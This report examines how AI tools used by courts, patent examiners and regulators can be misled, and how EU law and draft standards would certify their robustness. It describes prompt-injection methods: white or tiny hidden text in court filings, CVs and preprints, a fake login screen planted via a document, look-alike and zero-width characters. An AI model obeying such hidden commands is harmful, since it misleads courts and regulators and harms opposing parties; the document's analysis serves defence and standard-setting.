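# Certifying the adversarial robustness of AI tools used in regulation and enforcement

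## AI tools that judge compliance, and who has reason to mislead them

A compliance tool is an AI system whose output helps decide whether a person or firm has met a legal requirement. Courts use these tools to process incoming petitions, patent examiners use them to search for earlier inventions, and companies use them to read contracts and tenders. Many use a large language model, a program that responds to text with text, and the input often comes from someone with a stake in the result. A tool that does well on honest documents may therefore do badly in practice, where some people have reason to mislead it.

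A standard for certifying that a tool is hard to mislead has to state what evidence is sufficient. Some would have developers document their own process and set their own thresholds. Others favour fixed tests with a pass mark, mathematical proof, or trials by skilled attackers. Some doubt that testing the model can establish much and would put safeguards in the procedure around it. The choice matters legally in the European Union, where the AI Act lists law enforcement and the administration of justice as high-risk areas, according to a Mondaq article on the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines.

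In a hypothetical case, an environmental agency uses a language model to read monthly discharge reports from every factory in its region. The model flags any breach of the legal limit, 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre of waste water (30 mg/l). Inspectors visit the flagged factories and have time for few others. A factory that discharged 42 mg/l gains if the model passes its report. A competitor gains if the model wrongly flags a factory that discharged 22 mg/l, and might try to cause that error by sending the agency a complaint about the factory, with documents attached. Both can try to mislead the model through the text they submit, without any access to the model itself.

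### Three uses, and who writes the input

Agencies and courts use AI to screen what people file with them. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) turns away petitions that lack the basic requirements for admission. In May 2026 its technicians found petitions with hidden commands meant to make the court's AI ignore those filters, according to Jovem Pan's *STJ abre investigação para apurar uso de prompts de IA*. The input in this case comes from a litigant's lawyer, who wants a false clearance. The court's president, Herman Benjamin, vouched for its in-house system, STJ Logos, saying that it has specific instructions that stop the trick from working, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). The same week, lawyers from Brasília brought four of the court's judges a list of 11 criminal cases, all already decided, whose files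 showed signs of hidden commands. It is unclear whether the commands changed any of the 11 outcomes.

Patent examiners also work from text that the interested party wrote. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) confirms that examiners use AI features such as Similarity Search to look for earlier inventions. The law firm Kilpatrick notes that examiners run these searches on the applicant's specification, claims and abstract, and considers the incentive to cheat stronger here than in litigation. An applicant whose wording steers the search away from the closest earlier invention may get a patent they are not legally entitled to.

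When a firm uses an AI tool to check its own contracts or conduct, other people usually write some of what the tool reads, and they may have reason to mislead it even if the firm seems to have none. The one recent ruling on such use comes from Germany, where in 2025 the public procurement tribunal of Lower Saxony confirmed that companies are responsible when they rely on generic AI to review tender documents. This is according to von Rauch's *ChatGPT instead of an expert?*, a post on the site of Forgent AI, which sells specialised tendering software. In this kind of review, the documents come from the other side, and a supplier or an opponent in a lawsuit gains if the firm's software misses an awkward clause. When the tool monitors the firm's own conduct, employees write the messages it reads, and some of them benefit if it flags nothing. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* lists compliance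 monitors among the tools that hidden text could deceive. Management may also have an interest in a lenient tool, since a clean internal report is useful to show a regulator.

In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor, a security company, tested Vincent, the AI assistant in a legal research platform that more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments use. They inserted text into a document, disguised as a witness quotation. When a user asked Vincent for the document's quotations, a fake login screen that could pass on whatever the user typed appeared over the chat window, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. The platform's owner has since fixed the flaw. The attack targeted passwords, but an attacker who can make an assistant display a fake login screen might also make it misreport a clause.

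In the third use, a party offers AI output as evidence. On 7 April 2026 the STJ's Fifth Panel ruled unanimously in a habeas corpus case, HC 1.059.475-SP, concerning an investigation report produced with generative AI and titled a "technical report". The case appears in Polícia Civil de Santa Catarina's *Atualização de Jurisprudência Abril de 2026* (2026), a police digest of case law. An accuser who submits such a report gains if the output indicates guilt. A Polish road contractor, Exdrog, instead needed output that supported its own case, because it had to justify an abnormally low bid. Its 280-page explanation, partly AI-written, cited tax documents that do not exist. Rivals spotted the citations and appealed, and the National Appeals Chamber excluded the bid, according to Global Construction Review's *Contractor's road job bid thrown out over AI hallucinations*. Whoever offers AI output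 as evidence picks the tool, phrases the question and can run it again until the answer suits them, while the other side sees only the last run.

### Text that people cannot see and software can

Software that extracts text from a file also extracts text that a human reader cannot see, such as white letters on a white background, one-point type, and words placed beyond the page's edge. A writer can use hidden text to plant false facts or instructions for any AI system that reads the file. Security researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection.

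Job applicants hide both instructions and data in their CVs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran detectors over 196,682 CVs from the recruiting-software company hireEZ and found hidden material in about 1 per cent. More than 90 per cent of that material contained only data, such as lists of skills or made-up experience. By that count, fewer than one CV in 1,000 carried a hidden instruction. The proportion matters for test design because a tool that has learned to ignore instructions in documents may still treat hidden data as true. In the discharge example, the equivalent is an invisible line giving a reading of 24 mg/l beside the visible 42.

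Academic authors trying to influence AI tools have mostly used hidden instructions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) describes 18 preprints, identified in July 2025, with text aimed at AI systems that reviewers might use. Ten asked for a favourable review, three asked for a recommendation to accept, and two asked for both. The other three dictated an outline of the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses it should mention. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists 113 documents with hidden prompts: 65 CVs, 42 preprints, two theses, three blog posts and a book chapter. The prompt in one thesis would have ruined an AI summary instead of improving it. Lin and Murray both found their documents by searching the web for phrases known from earlier cases, so their counts are lower bounds and would miss any author who removed the hidden text before posting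 the file.

Court filings now supply the largest body of cases directly relevant to compliance tools. In November 2025, when courts were starting to use AI to summarise filings and check them against court rules, *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* by Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, raised the possibility of filings that mislead the AI. Schlegel presented this as a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary. That same year, a lawyer in São Paulo filed a petition containing white text that told any AI agent to waive the court fees, grant urgent relief and summon the defendant, a bank. The court noticed the text only in May 2026, according to *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026). The law firm said it was investigating how the text got there.

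Tavares also describes a case in which the complainant's side stood to gain from misleading an AI. In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, hidden text on all 20 pages of an appeal instructed chatbots to slant any summary towards the claimant and against the defendant bank. The bank's lawyers discovered it, and the judge fined the claimant's lawyer R$8,100. In Parauapebas, Pará, a labour court fined two lawyers about R$84,000 for text asking an AI to contest their petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is a defendant's job, so the more likely target was software used by the defendant's lawyers, although the two lawyers said they had meant to protect their client from AI. Mondaq treats the text as aimed at the tribunal's system and reports that the system caught it.

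Cases of hidden commands in court filings have continued to appear. In September 2026 two justices of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court voted to fine a lawyer in that court's first such case. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reported that the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish". By November the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026).

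In August 2026, a Connecticut judge withdrew a litigant's right to file electronically because he had hidden instructions for AI tools in tiny white type in several filings against a healthcare company. The judge had read a printed copy, and the state's courts do not use AI on filings. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* explains that the judge held the attempt was wrong whether or not it reached a machine.

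There appears to be no documented case so far of hidden commands in public tenders or submissions to regulatory agencies. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* describes simulated attacks on a mock assistant for municipal aid applications, using six objectives, five ways of delivering the hidden text and four language models. The lack of documented cases at real agencies is only weakly reassuring, because an agency that doesn't look for hidden commands won't find them. The STJ's president said in May 2026 that the court was mapping every attempt to plant them, GZH reported.

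Hidden text works in some set-ups and not in others. When Lin explicitly asked a model for a critical review, the hidden prompts changed nothing, but earlier research that Lin cites found that injected text could raise review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. The public evidence from courts leans towards failed attempts, because a successful one gives nobody a reason to look. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, sent them a technical note on the risk in June 2026. *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) warns that hidden text in an attachment, a comment or a file's metadata can lead a model to drop an argument or favour one side, and that the resulting summary may still look impartial. The remedies it proposes are changes to the procedure around the model.

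Some authors claim they hid the instructions to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. Murray found one preprint whose hidden text contained only a request for a telltale phrase in the review. Lin accepts that a real trap would look like this, but rejects that excuse for hidden requests for praise. A certifier can leave motive to the disciplinary bodies, because a tool that follows a well-meant hidden command will probably follow a dishonest one too.

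### Attackers, accidents and proofs

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps giving correct outputs when someone chooses the input to cause an error. Testers measure it with perturbations, which are changes made to an input to see whether the output changes. A tester of the discharge model might take the report that states 42 mg/l, misspell a word or insert an invisible character, and check whether the model still flags the report. Hidden text is also a perturbation. Murray compares it to the adversarial examples of machine-learning research, which look unchanged to a person but produce a very different result.

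No system is robust against everything, so a test needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and how often they can try. Zhang and colleagues give a clear one for CVs. Their attacker is an applicant who wants a better ranking and has full control over the PDF, including colours, font sizes and layers. The applicant knows that employers use automated screening but has no access to the system and cannot query it. The factory in the invented example has an advantage over the applicant because it files twelve reports a year and, after each one, learns something about the model from whether an inspector turns up. Passing a test against the applicant would therefore not show that a tool can withstand the factory.

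Ordinary noise is error that nobody introduces on purpose, as when a scanner smudges a digit and character-recognition software misreads it. When Murray ran a detector for hidden prompts over 3,257 accepted conference papers, it raised three alarms, all of them false and caused by character-recognition errors, two on non-English letters and one on very small type. Careless mistakes also count as noise. The Polish chamber attributed Exdrog's nonexistent tax documents to oversight, and a technical note from the Minas Gerais courts, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), distinguishes deliberate hidden commands from careless errors with AI.

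Suppose the discharge model misses a breach in one out of every 1,000 ways of wording it. For factories that aren't trying to mislead the model, it will miss about one breach in 1,000. But a factory that has found one of the wordings the model misses can use it every month, and the model will miss the breach every time. Accuracy on ordinary documents is an average over whatever inputs arrive, so it doesn't measure how the model performs against someone searching for the worst input they can find.

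A certificate is a formal statement that a system meets a standard, based on whatever evidence the standard accepts. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated size can alter the system's output. Machine-learning researchers often call this proof a certificate too, but either can exist without the other. If *f*(*x*) is the tool's answer on a document *x*, and *S*(*x*) is the set of all versions of *x* within the stated size of change, the guarantee proves that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*). A test can try only some of those versions. An agency could certify the discharge model on paperwork alone. A mathematician could prove that misspelling any two words of a report never changes the model's answer, but the proof would not cover a hidden paragraph. It also would not show that the answer is right. If the model wrongly passes the 42 mg/l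 report, the guarantee ensures that it still passes the report with two words misspelled.

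## The case for a documented process with thresholds set by the provider

The EU's AI Act will soon subject some compliance tools, including those that help judges decide cases, to something close to certification on paperwork alone. The provider (the body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service) works out which attacks matter, tests for them, records the results and declares the system compliant. Supporters of this approach think no outsider could write a single test with a single threshold that suits a court, a factory inspectorate and a contracts department. Critics reply that it lets providers judge their own systems.

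### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) of the Act requires providers to give high-risk systems an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it over the system's life. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, reprints the whole article in its robustness guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025).

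The Act uses "robustness" and "cybersecurity" differently from machine-learning researchers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, show that paragraph 4 covers unintended causes and paragraph 5 deliberate ones. What researchers call adversarial robustness therefore mostly belongs under "cybersecurity" in the Act, while the Act's "robustness" means coping with accidents. For example, paragraph 4 applies if a scanner smudges a digit in a factory's discharge report, and paragraph 5 applies if the factory adds an invisible line. A buyer who reads "robustness" in a European declaration should not assume that anyone has tested the system by attacking it.

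The two paragraphs also differ in strictness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks, with measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower duty for attacks and suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own faults than over what outsiders do. They also explain that the law cannot expect full resistance, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. The provider has to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A lower duty for attacks is awkward for a compliance tool, because the people who write its input may be the most likely cause of a serious error.

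A sensible reading of "unauthorised third parties" would cover the factory, which is allowed and even required to file reports but has no permission to steer the model's answer. The phrase hardly fits managers who set up their own firm's compliance monitor to be lenient, or a litigant who runs a chatbot ten times and files the most favourable answer, so paragraph 5 does little about either of them.

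Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring each component to be assessed separately and the provider to combine the results into a judgement on the system. For a tool that reads filed documents, the components include the software that extracts text from PDFs, which is where white text gets through.

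They also propose a test that counts a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with hand-written rules. Suppose a factory hides the instruction "report this site as compliant". A simple program that looks for a number followed by "mg/l" would ignore it, so the weakness is specific to AI. But if the factory hides a false reading of 24 mg/l, the simple program might pick that up too. On this test, the false reading exploits an ordinary weakness, which Article 15 covers in general terms but without listing particular measures. That matters because most of the hidden material that Zhang and colleagues found in CVs was data of this kind.

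### Which compliance tools the Act covers

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems with particular uses in the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice among those areas.

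Courts are the clearest case. Annex III, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and the submissions, finds the relevant law and drafts all or part of a judgment. Such a system reads the kind of text in which Brazilian lawyers hid commands. Annex III also covers tools that help the authorities examine asylum applications, including the reliability of the evidence.

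Whether an enforcement agency's tool counts as high-risk depends on the kind of proceeding. The Act defines law enforcement as work by or for law enforcement authorities against criminal offences, and it treats tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 59*, part of the Act's preamble, systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities, or for administrative work by financial intelligence units under anti-money-laundering law, should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. Recitals are not binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them great weight.

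Rizzo and Hassan (2024) compared this treatment with the US executive order on AI then in force and concluded that both seemed to put tax-related AI in a lower risk class. They doubted whether either framework would effectively reach tax authorities. Yet a tax return is written by someone who gains if the software misreads it. The risk classes follow the harm a system can do to people's health, safety and rights, and take little account of how strongly people are motivated to mislead it.

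The environmental agency in the discharge example would probably fall outside law enforcement too, as long as it is checking a permit limit in an administrative procedure. If the agency also uses the model to investigate environmental crimes, the model may come under law enforcement. The two uses will be hard to separate in practice, since a report flagged in a routine check can lead to a prosecution.

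Most tools that firms use on their own documents also appear to fall outside Annex III. None of its eight areas obviously covers software that reviews contracts or tenders. Software that monitors employees' messages is more likely to be covered, because the annex includes the management of workers. The provider's stated purpose also matters. A legal research assistant sold to law firms seems not to be subject to Article 15, but the same software would have to meet it if sold to judges to help them decide cases.

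Even a system in a listed area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes that assessment, documents it before putting the system on the market, and gives it to national authorities on request. A provider might argue that a tool that only checks whether a petition is complete poses no such risk. Systems that profile people do not qualify. The European Commission's example is software that estimates the danger to a victim of domestic violence.

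In May 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which cover all these boundaries.

### Self-assessment, and the delay to December 2027

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. For biometric systems, an outside assessor, called a notified body, may have to take part. For the other seven areas of Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment alone, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. A high-risk compliance tool that reads text will therefore almost always be self-assessed, however high the stakes.

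Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies the design and development process. At each step the provider reviews its own records, so the quality of the evidence on attacks depends on what it chose to test when compiling them.

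Courts and agencies that build their own tools are also providers under the Act, whose definition includes public authorities. An EU court with an in-house system like Brazil's STJ Logos would both decide what the system must withstand and rely on the system. An organisation that uses someone else's general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can also become a provider. The original provider must then disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

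The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The regulation also lets small and medium-sized providers, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", submit simplified technical documentation. These firms still have to meet the same requirements, but this is a real concession because the system of control relies on documentation.

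Systems already in use get more time. If a provider puts the first unit of a type and model into service before 2 December 2027, the Act will cover that type only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling units. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 15 applies. A private firm's high-risk tool has no final deadline. The rule may even discourage improvement, since a provider that redesigns an old tool to resist hidden text could become subject to the full set of obligations.

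### What the draft standards contain

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The standard that matters most for deliberate attacks is the draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which produced it, submitted it to their members for comment on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. Following the draft does not yet give providers a presumption of compliance.

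It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and gives the example of an image with artificial noise added. The word "small" is harder to apply to text. One invisible line in a discharge report probably counts as a small perturbation, but a page of hidden claims, or a report that the factory has reworded from beginning to end, probably does not.

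Two other definitions in the draft cover much of the gap. One defines indirect prompt injection as instructions embedded in data that an AI system later processes. The other defines model evasion as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. A provider that tested only for small perturbations would therefore miss attacks that the draft defines.

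The last two of the draft's four opening principles bear directly on thresholds. Under Principle 3, a provider may use an alternative when a security technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is because security techniques are still developing and are not equally mature for every kind of system. Under Principle 4, the aim is "appropriate cybersecurity resilience" in line with the state of the art, without a guarantee against all possible attacks. A provider that conforms to the standard will thus have shown that it dealt with the risks in a reasoned way, but not that its system is impossible to mislead.

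The clauses follow the order in which a provider would work. For the discharge model, the provider would first record the circumstances: factories write the reports, they file monthly, and a false pass saves them money. It would then identify weaknesses, such as text extraction that picks up invisible characters, and threats, such as a factory that learns from each inspection it escapes. It would decide which risks to accept and choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the rest, before moving on to testing and documentation.

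Clause 11 deals with testing. The table of contents lists separate headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, making assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing, and acceptance criteria. In red-team testing, skilled people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. The standard will therefore have sections on the main parts of a threat model. But CEN and CENELEC have made only the opening pages public and sell the rest, and the public pages don't show whether the acceptance criteria include a numerical threshold or who sets it. The sections on red-team testing and acceptance criteria share a single page with parts of two other topics, so neither can go into much detail.

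According to the scope statement, there will be "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Principle 3 lets the provider substitute a different measure and justify it. How the criteria fit with this principle will depend largely on the unpublished clauses.

Work on accuracy and on robustness in the Act's sense is further behind. In November 2026 *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, listed the accuracy and robustness part, prEN 18229-2, as a draft dated January 2027. It also listed a separate part on robustness alone, 18229-5, as a project that began on 4 August 2026, but showed no draft. The Commission had originally asked for all the standards by 30 April 2025.

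Some providers may never need prEN 18282, because the European Union's amending regulation confirms another route through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. An AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

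### How a provider sets its own threshold

Until the standards arrive, the most detailed official description of the process is a guide from Spain's AESIA, last revised in December 2025. The agency wrote the non-binding guide for a pilot scheme in which companies try out the Act's requirements. Under the guide, the provider decides how robust the system needs to be and which metrics to use, plans and runs experiments, analyses and interprets the results, and then decides whether the system is robust enough. The provider guarantees minimum values for those metrics in the technical documentation. If the system later falls below them, the provider has to correct it or, if it cannot, revise the documentation and notify the deployers, the organisations that use the system.

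One of the guide's worked examples is a compliance tool that police use to identify false crime reports. The error they most want to avoid is labelling a true report as false. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly replaces 5 per cent of the words in each using a broad Spanish vocabulary, and studies how sensitive the system is to this.

This is a reasonable test for accidents, and AESIA covers deliberate attacks mostly in a separate guide on cybersecurity. The police would learn little from it about whether someone could word a false report to get it past the software. Suppose one variant in 1,000 misleads the system. A tester who tries 100 random variants has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. An attacker can search deliberately and needs to find only one variant that works. A provider could therefore follow every step of the Spanish procedure,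 record an excellent result and still know almost nothing about its system's adversarial robustness.

### Why leave the threshold to the provider

The best argument for this approach is that compliance tools differ in how much harm an error does and in who might attack them. An inspector loses a day if the discharge model flags a clean factory, but a victim may get no help if the Spanish police tool labels a true report as false. A factory that files every month can also learn far more about a tool than a job applicant can. A single limit, such as a maximum of 5 per cent of attacks succeeding, might be too strict for a tool that only sorts files for a human reader and far too lax for one that drafts judgments.

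Attacks also change faster than standards do. A committee that fixed its list of attacks in 2024 could easily have left out the hidden commands that came to light in Brazilian courts in 2026. In Europe, a numerical threshold agreed by the original deadline of April 2025 would have been more than two and a half years old when the law took effect, and revising it would mean going back through the same committees. The duty in the Act needs no such revision, because providers have to take account of the state of the art, and a system without better defences stops being appropriate as those defences become normal.

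A documented process also produces a record that outsiders can check for gaps. To support an assurance like the one the president of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice gave for STJ Logos, the developers would have to record which attacks they tried, what they assumed about the attacker, how often the attacks worked and why they considered the result good enough. With only a pass on a fixed test, outsiders can't tell why anyone chose that test for that use.

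These are good reasons for thresholds that vary by use and change over time, but weaker reasons for letting the provider choose them. The agency that will rely on the discharge model, a regulator or an independent laboratory could set the limit and revise it every year. The usual answer is that the provider knows the system best and that public bodies lack the staff. The late arrival of national authorities supports the point about staff. But an authority without the staff to set thresholds will also struggle to check the ones that providers set.

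### The risk of an easy threshold

If a harmonised standard prescribes only a process, a provider could follow every step, choose a threshold its system already meets, and still benefit from the presumption of compliance without falsifying anything. Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers often measure robustness as the fall in accuracy between ordinary and altered inputs, and that the same model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than another. They compare this with "fairness hacking", which means picking whichever fairness metric gives the most flattering result.

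The discharge model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the provider tests it on 1,000 reports, of which 50 show a breach. On the ordinary versions, the model flags 48 of the 50 breaches and correctly passes all 950 clean reports, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent. The tester then adds hidden text to the 50 reports that show a breach, and the model now flags only 24. Accuracy falls to 97.4 per cent. If the provider's threshold allows a fall of up to 3 percentage points, the model passes even though it now misses half of the breaches it used to catch.

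When the attack affects only reports of breaches, the fall in accuracy equals the share of breaches in the test set multiplied by the fall in the detection rate. Here that is 5 per cent of 48 points, or 2.4 points. If only 1 per cent of the reports showed a breach, the same attack would lower accuracy by less than half a point. The rarer breaches are, the more this measure understates a tool's vulnerability, and breaches are usually rare because most people comply with most rules.

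The Spanish guide has a similar loophole. When a system is not robust enough, AESIA tells the provider to fix the deficiency, for example by adding measures, rethinking the experiments, changing how it collects the data or correcting the analysis. The provider repeats the cycle until the system reaches its goal. A provider under commercial pressure could therefore keep redesigning a sound experiment until the system passes, and the final documentation might look the same as if it had redesigned a flawed experiment for honest reasons.

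Defenders of the process reply that a presumption of compliance can be rebutted. The legal duty is still to reach an appropriate level of security, and a threshold that lets half of all attacks through would be hard to defend as appropriate for a tool used to enforce a legal limit. The technical documentation must give national authorities enough information to assess compliance, so they could find a weak threshold there. The standard can also narrow the provider's choice. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to specify how providers should choose an accuracy measure, especially when they will use it to assess robustness. The acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 may yet do some of this.

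The reply depends on somebody opening the file. An authority usually does so after a complaint or a visible failure, and a successful attack on a compliance tool tends to produce neither. A factory that escapes an inspection will not report it, and the agency sees only a clean report. People hurt by ordinary products complain, which exposes manufacturers that set their limits too low, but the person who benefits from a compliance tool's failure is often the only one who knows about it. The objection therefore has more force for compliance tools than for most of the products European product law was built around.

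A standard could meet much of the objection without imposing a universal number. It could require the provider to set the threshold before testing begins and to keep the results of every round, including the failures. It could also require separate figures for missed violations and false accusations, so that a high overall accuracy figure could not hide a high rate of either. Finally, it could require the deployer to agree to the threshold in writing, since the deployer bears the consequences of a weak one. That agreement would add nothing when a court or an agency has built the tool itself, because the provider and the deployer are then the same body.

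## The case for fixed tests with a pass mark, including tests that alter characters

If the provider shouldn't choose its own test, someone else could write a standard that specifies which changes a tester makes to a set of documents and the highest acceptable failure rate. Any competent laboratory could then run the test and reach the same verdict. Character-level perturbations are a natural place to start because a program can generate thousands of them and most clearly don't change a document's meaning. They also show how much a result depends on details that a standard could easily omit.

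### How a character-level test works

Typing errors are the simplest character-level perturbation. A program replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swaps two adjacent letters, or inserts or drops one. Simulated scanning errors copy the mistakes of character-recognition software, such as confusing "rn" with "m" or splitting a word in two. Such errors are common in real legal documents. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of software that detects injected instructions in contracts, sampled 120 documents from each of two collections. Stray spaces inside words, such as "Govern ment", appeared in 90 per cent of the first sample and all of the second, so a tool that can't handle them will fail on honest filings.

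Look-alike characters are harder to explain as accidents. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different code, so software treats them as different letters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes how to put such characters into homework questions, and reports that this method misled all modern language models. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the page. If a factory types one between the digits of "42", an inspector still sees 42, but the model receives a 4 and a 2 separated by another character.

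The dose is how many words the program alters and how many characters it alters in each. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the words, changing one character in each.

The tester also has to leave some of the text unaltered. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a typo test that alters only letters, and in ordinary questions only those in the text of the problem, so that the instructions and the markers for the answer format stay intact. In a discharge report, the numbers must stay intact too. Swapping the digits of 42 gives 24, which is below the limit of 30 mg/l, so a model that passes the altered report has read it correctly.

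Most tests choose at random which positions to alter, which makes them very different from an attack. Suppose a discharge report has 300 words and the model's answer depends on three of them. A program that alters 30 words at random will alter all three in only about one version in 1,000. A factory that knows or guesses which words matter can alter only those three. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* describes a program that finds good positions by querying the model repeatedly, and reports successful attacks on BERT and Llama 2, both now old models.

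Language models are sensitive to small changes in spelling because they process text as tokens, which are common words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A model might receive "exceeded" as one token but "exceedde" as three fragments that rarely appeared together in its training text. Zhu and colleagues found that such fragments take up a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs parts of a text against each other. Filler words such as "um" also lengthened the text but did almost no harm.

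To test this explanation, they repaired the damage inside four small models working on arithmetic problems. Restoring the original attention pattern while leaving the broken tokens in place made three of the four significantly worse. Restoring only the tokens clearly helped one. Restoring both recovered between 45 and 71 per cent of the lost accuracy in three models and did not help the fourth. Spell-checking the text, or asking the model to repair it first, did not reliably restore performance, so a provider can't assume that putting a spell-checker in front of the model will solve the problem.

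Performance fell most on the arithmetic problems, and damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures. Zhu and colleagues explain that a model can often recover a damaged word from the rest of the text, but a number may appear only once. Some of those failures may not reflect a weakness in the model, since nobody could recover the original answer if the program had turned one valid number into another. Still, a discharge report resembles an arithmetic problem because the whole decision can rest on a figure that appears in one place.

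### Two ways to score the result

The first measure is the performance drop. If *A* is the share of correct outputs on the original documents and *A*′ the share on the altered ones, then

drop = *A* − *A*′.

The second is the flip rate, the share of documents on which the output changes, whether or not it was right to begin with. For *n* documents, where *f*(*x*) is the tool's output on the original and *f*(*x*′) its output on the altered version,

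flip rate = (number of documents with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / *n*.

In the earlier example of 1,000 discharge reports, the model caught 48 of the 50 breaches and passed all 950 clean reports, so *A* is 99.8 per cent. The tester now swaps two adjacent letters in one word out of ten. The model misses five breaches that it caught before, catches one that it missed before, and wrongly flags ten clean reports. It is right about 44 breaches and 940 clean reports, so *A*′ is 98.4 per cent and the drop is 1.4 percentage points. Sixteen outputs changed, so the flip rate is 1.6 per cent.

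The two figures differ because one of the flips corrected a mistake. When the output is yes or no, the drop in accuracy equals the number of newly wrong answers minus the number of newly right ones, divided by *n*. If a tool's answers changed on 100 reports, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, it would show no drop, even though it had treated 100 factories differently because of how their reports were typed.

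An agency could measure the flip rate on its own backlog of reports without knowing the right answers. But a model that passes every report has a flip rate of zero, so a standard needs both measures.

The overall flip rate again understates the damage to enforcement. The model lost five of the 48 breaches it used to catch (10.4 per cent) and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the clean reports. It would meet a pass mark of 2 per cent on the overall flip rate but fail one of 5 per cent on lost breaches.

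### The draft international standard

The most developed standard for tests of this kind is DIS 24029-3, a draft dated 8 December 2025 from the international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the kind of program on which language models are built.

Under the draft, an organisation first specifies the perturbations its system should withstand, how strong they are and why it chose them. It then sets thresholds and justifies them in writing before testing robustness. If it sets none at the outset, it must set them during development, in light of how the system performs on ordinary data. The organisation tests each perturbation separately where possible, then tests meaningful combinations, and repeats the assessment on fresh data once the system is in use. Riskier applications need more frequent checks.

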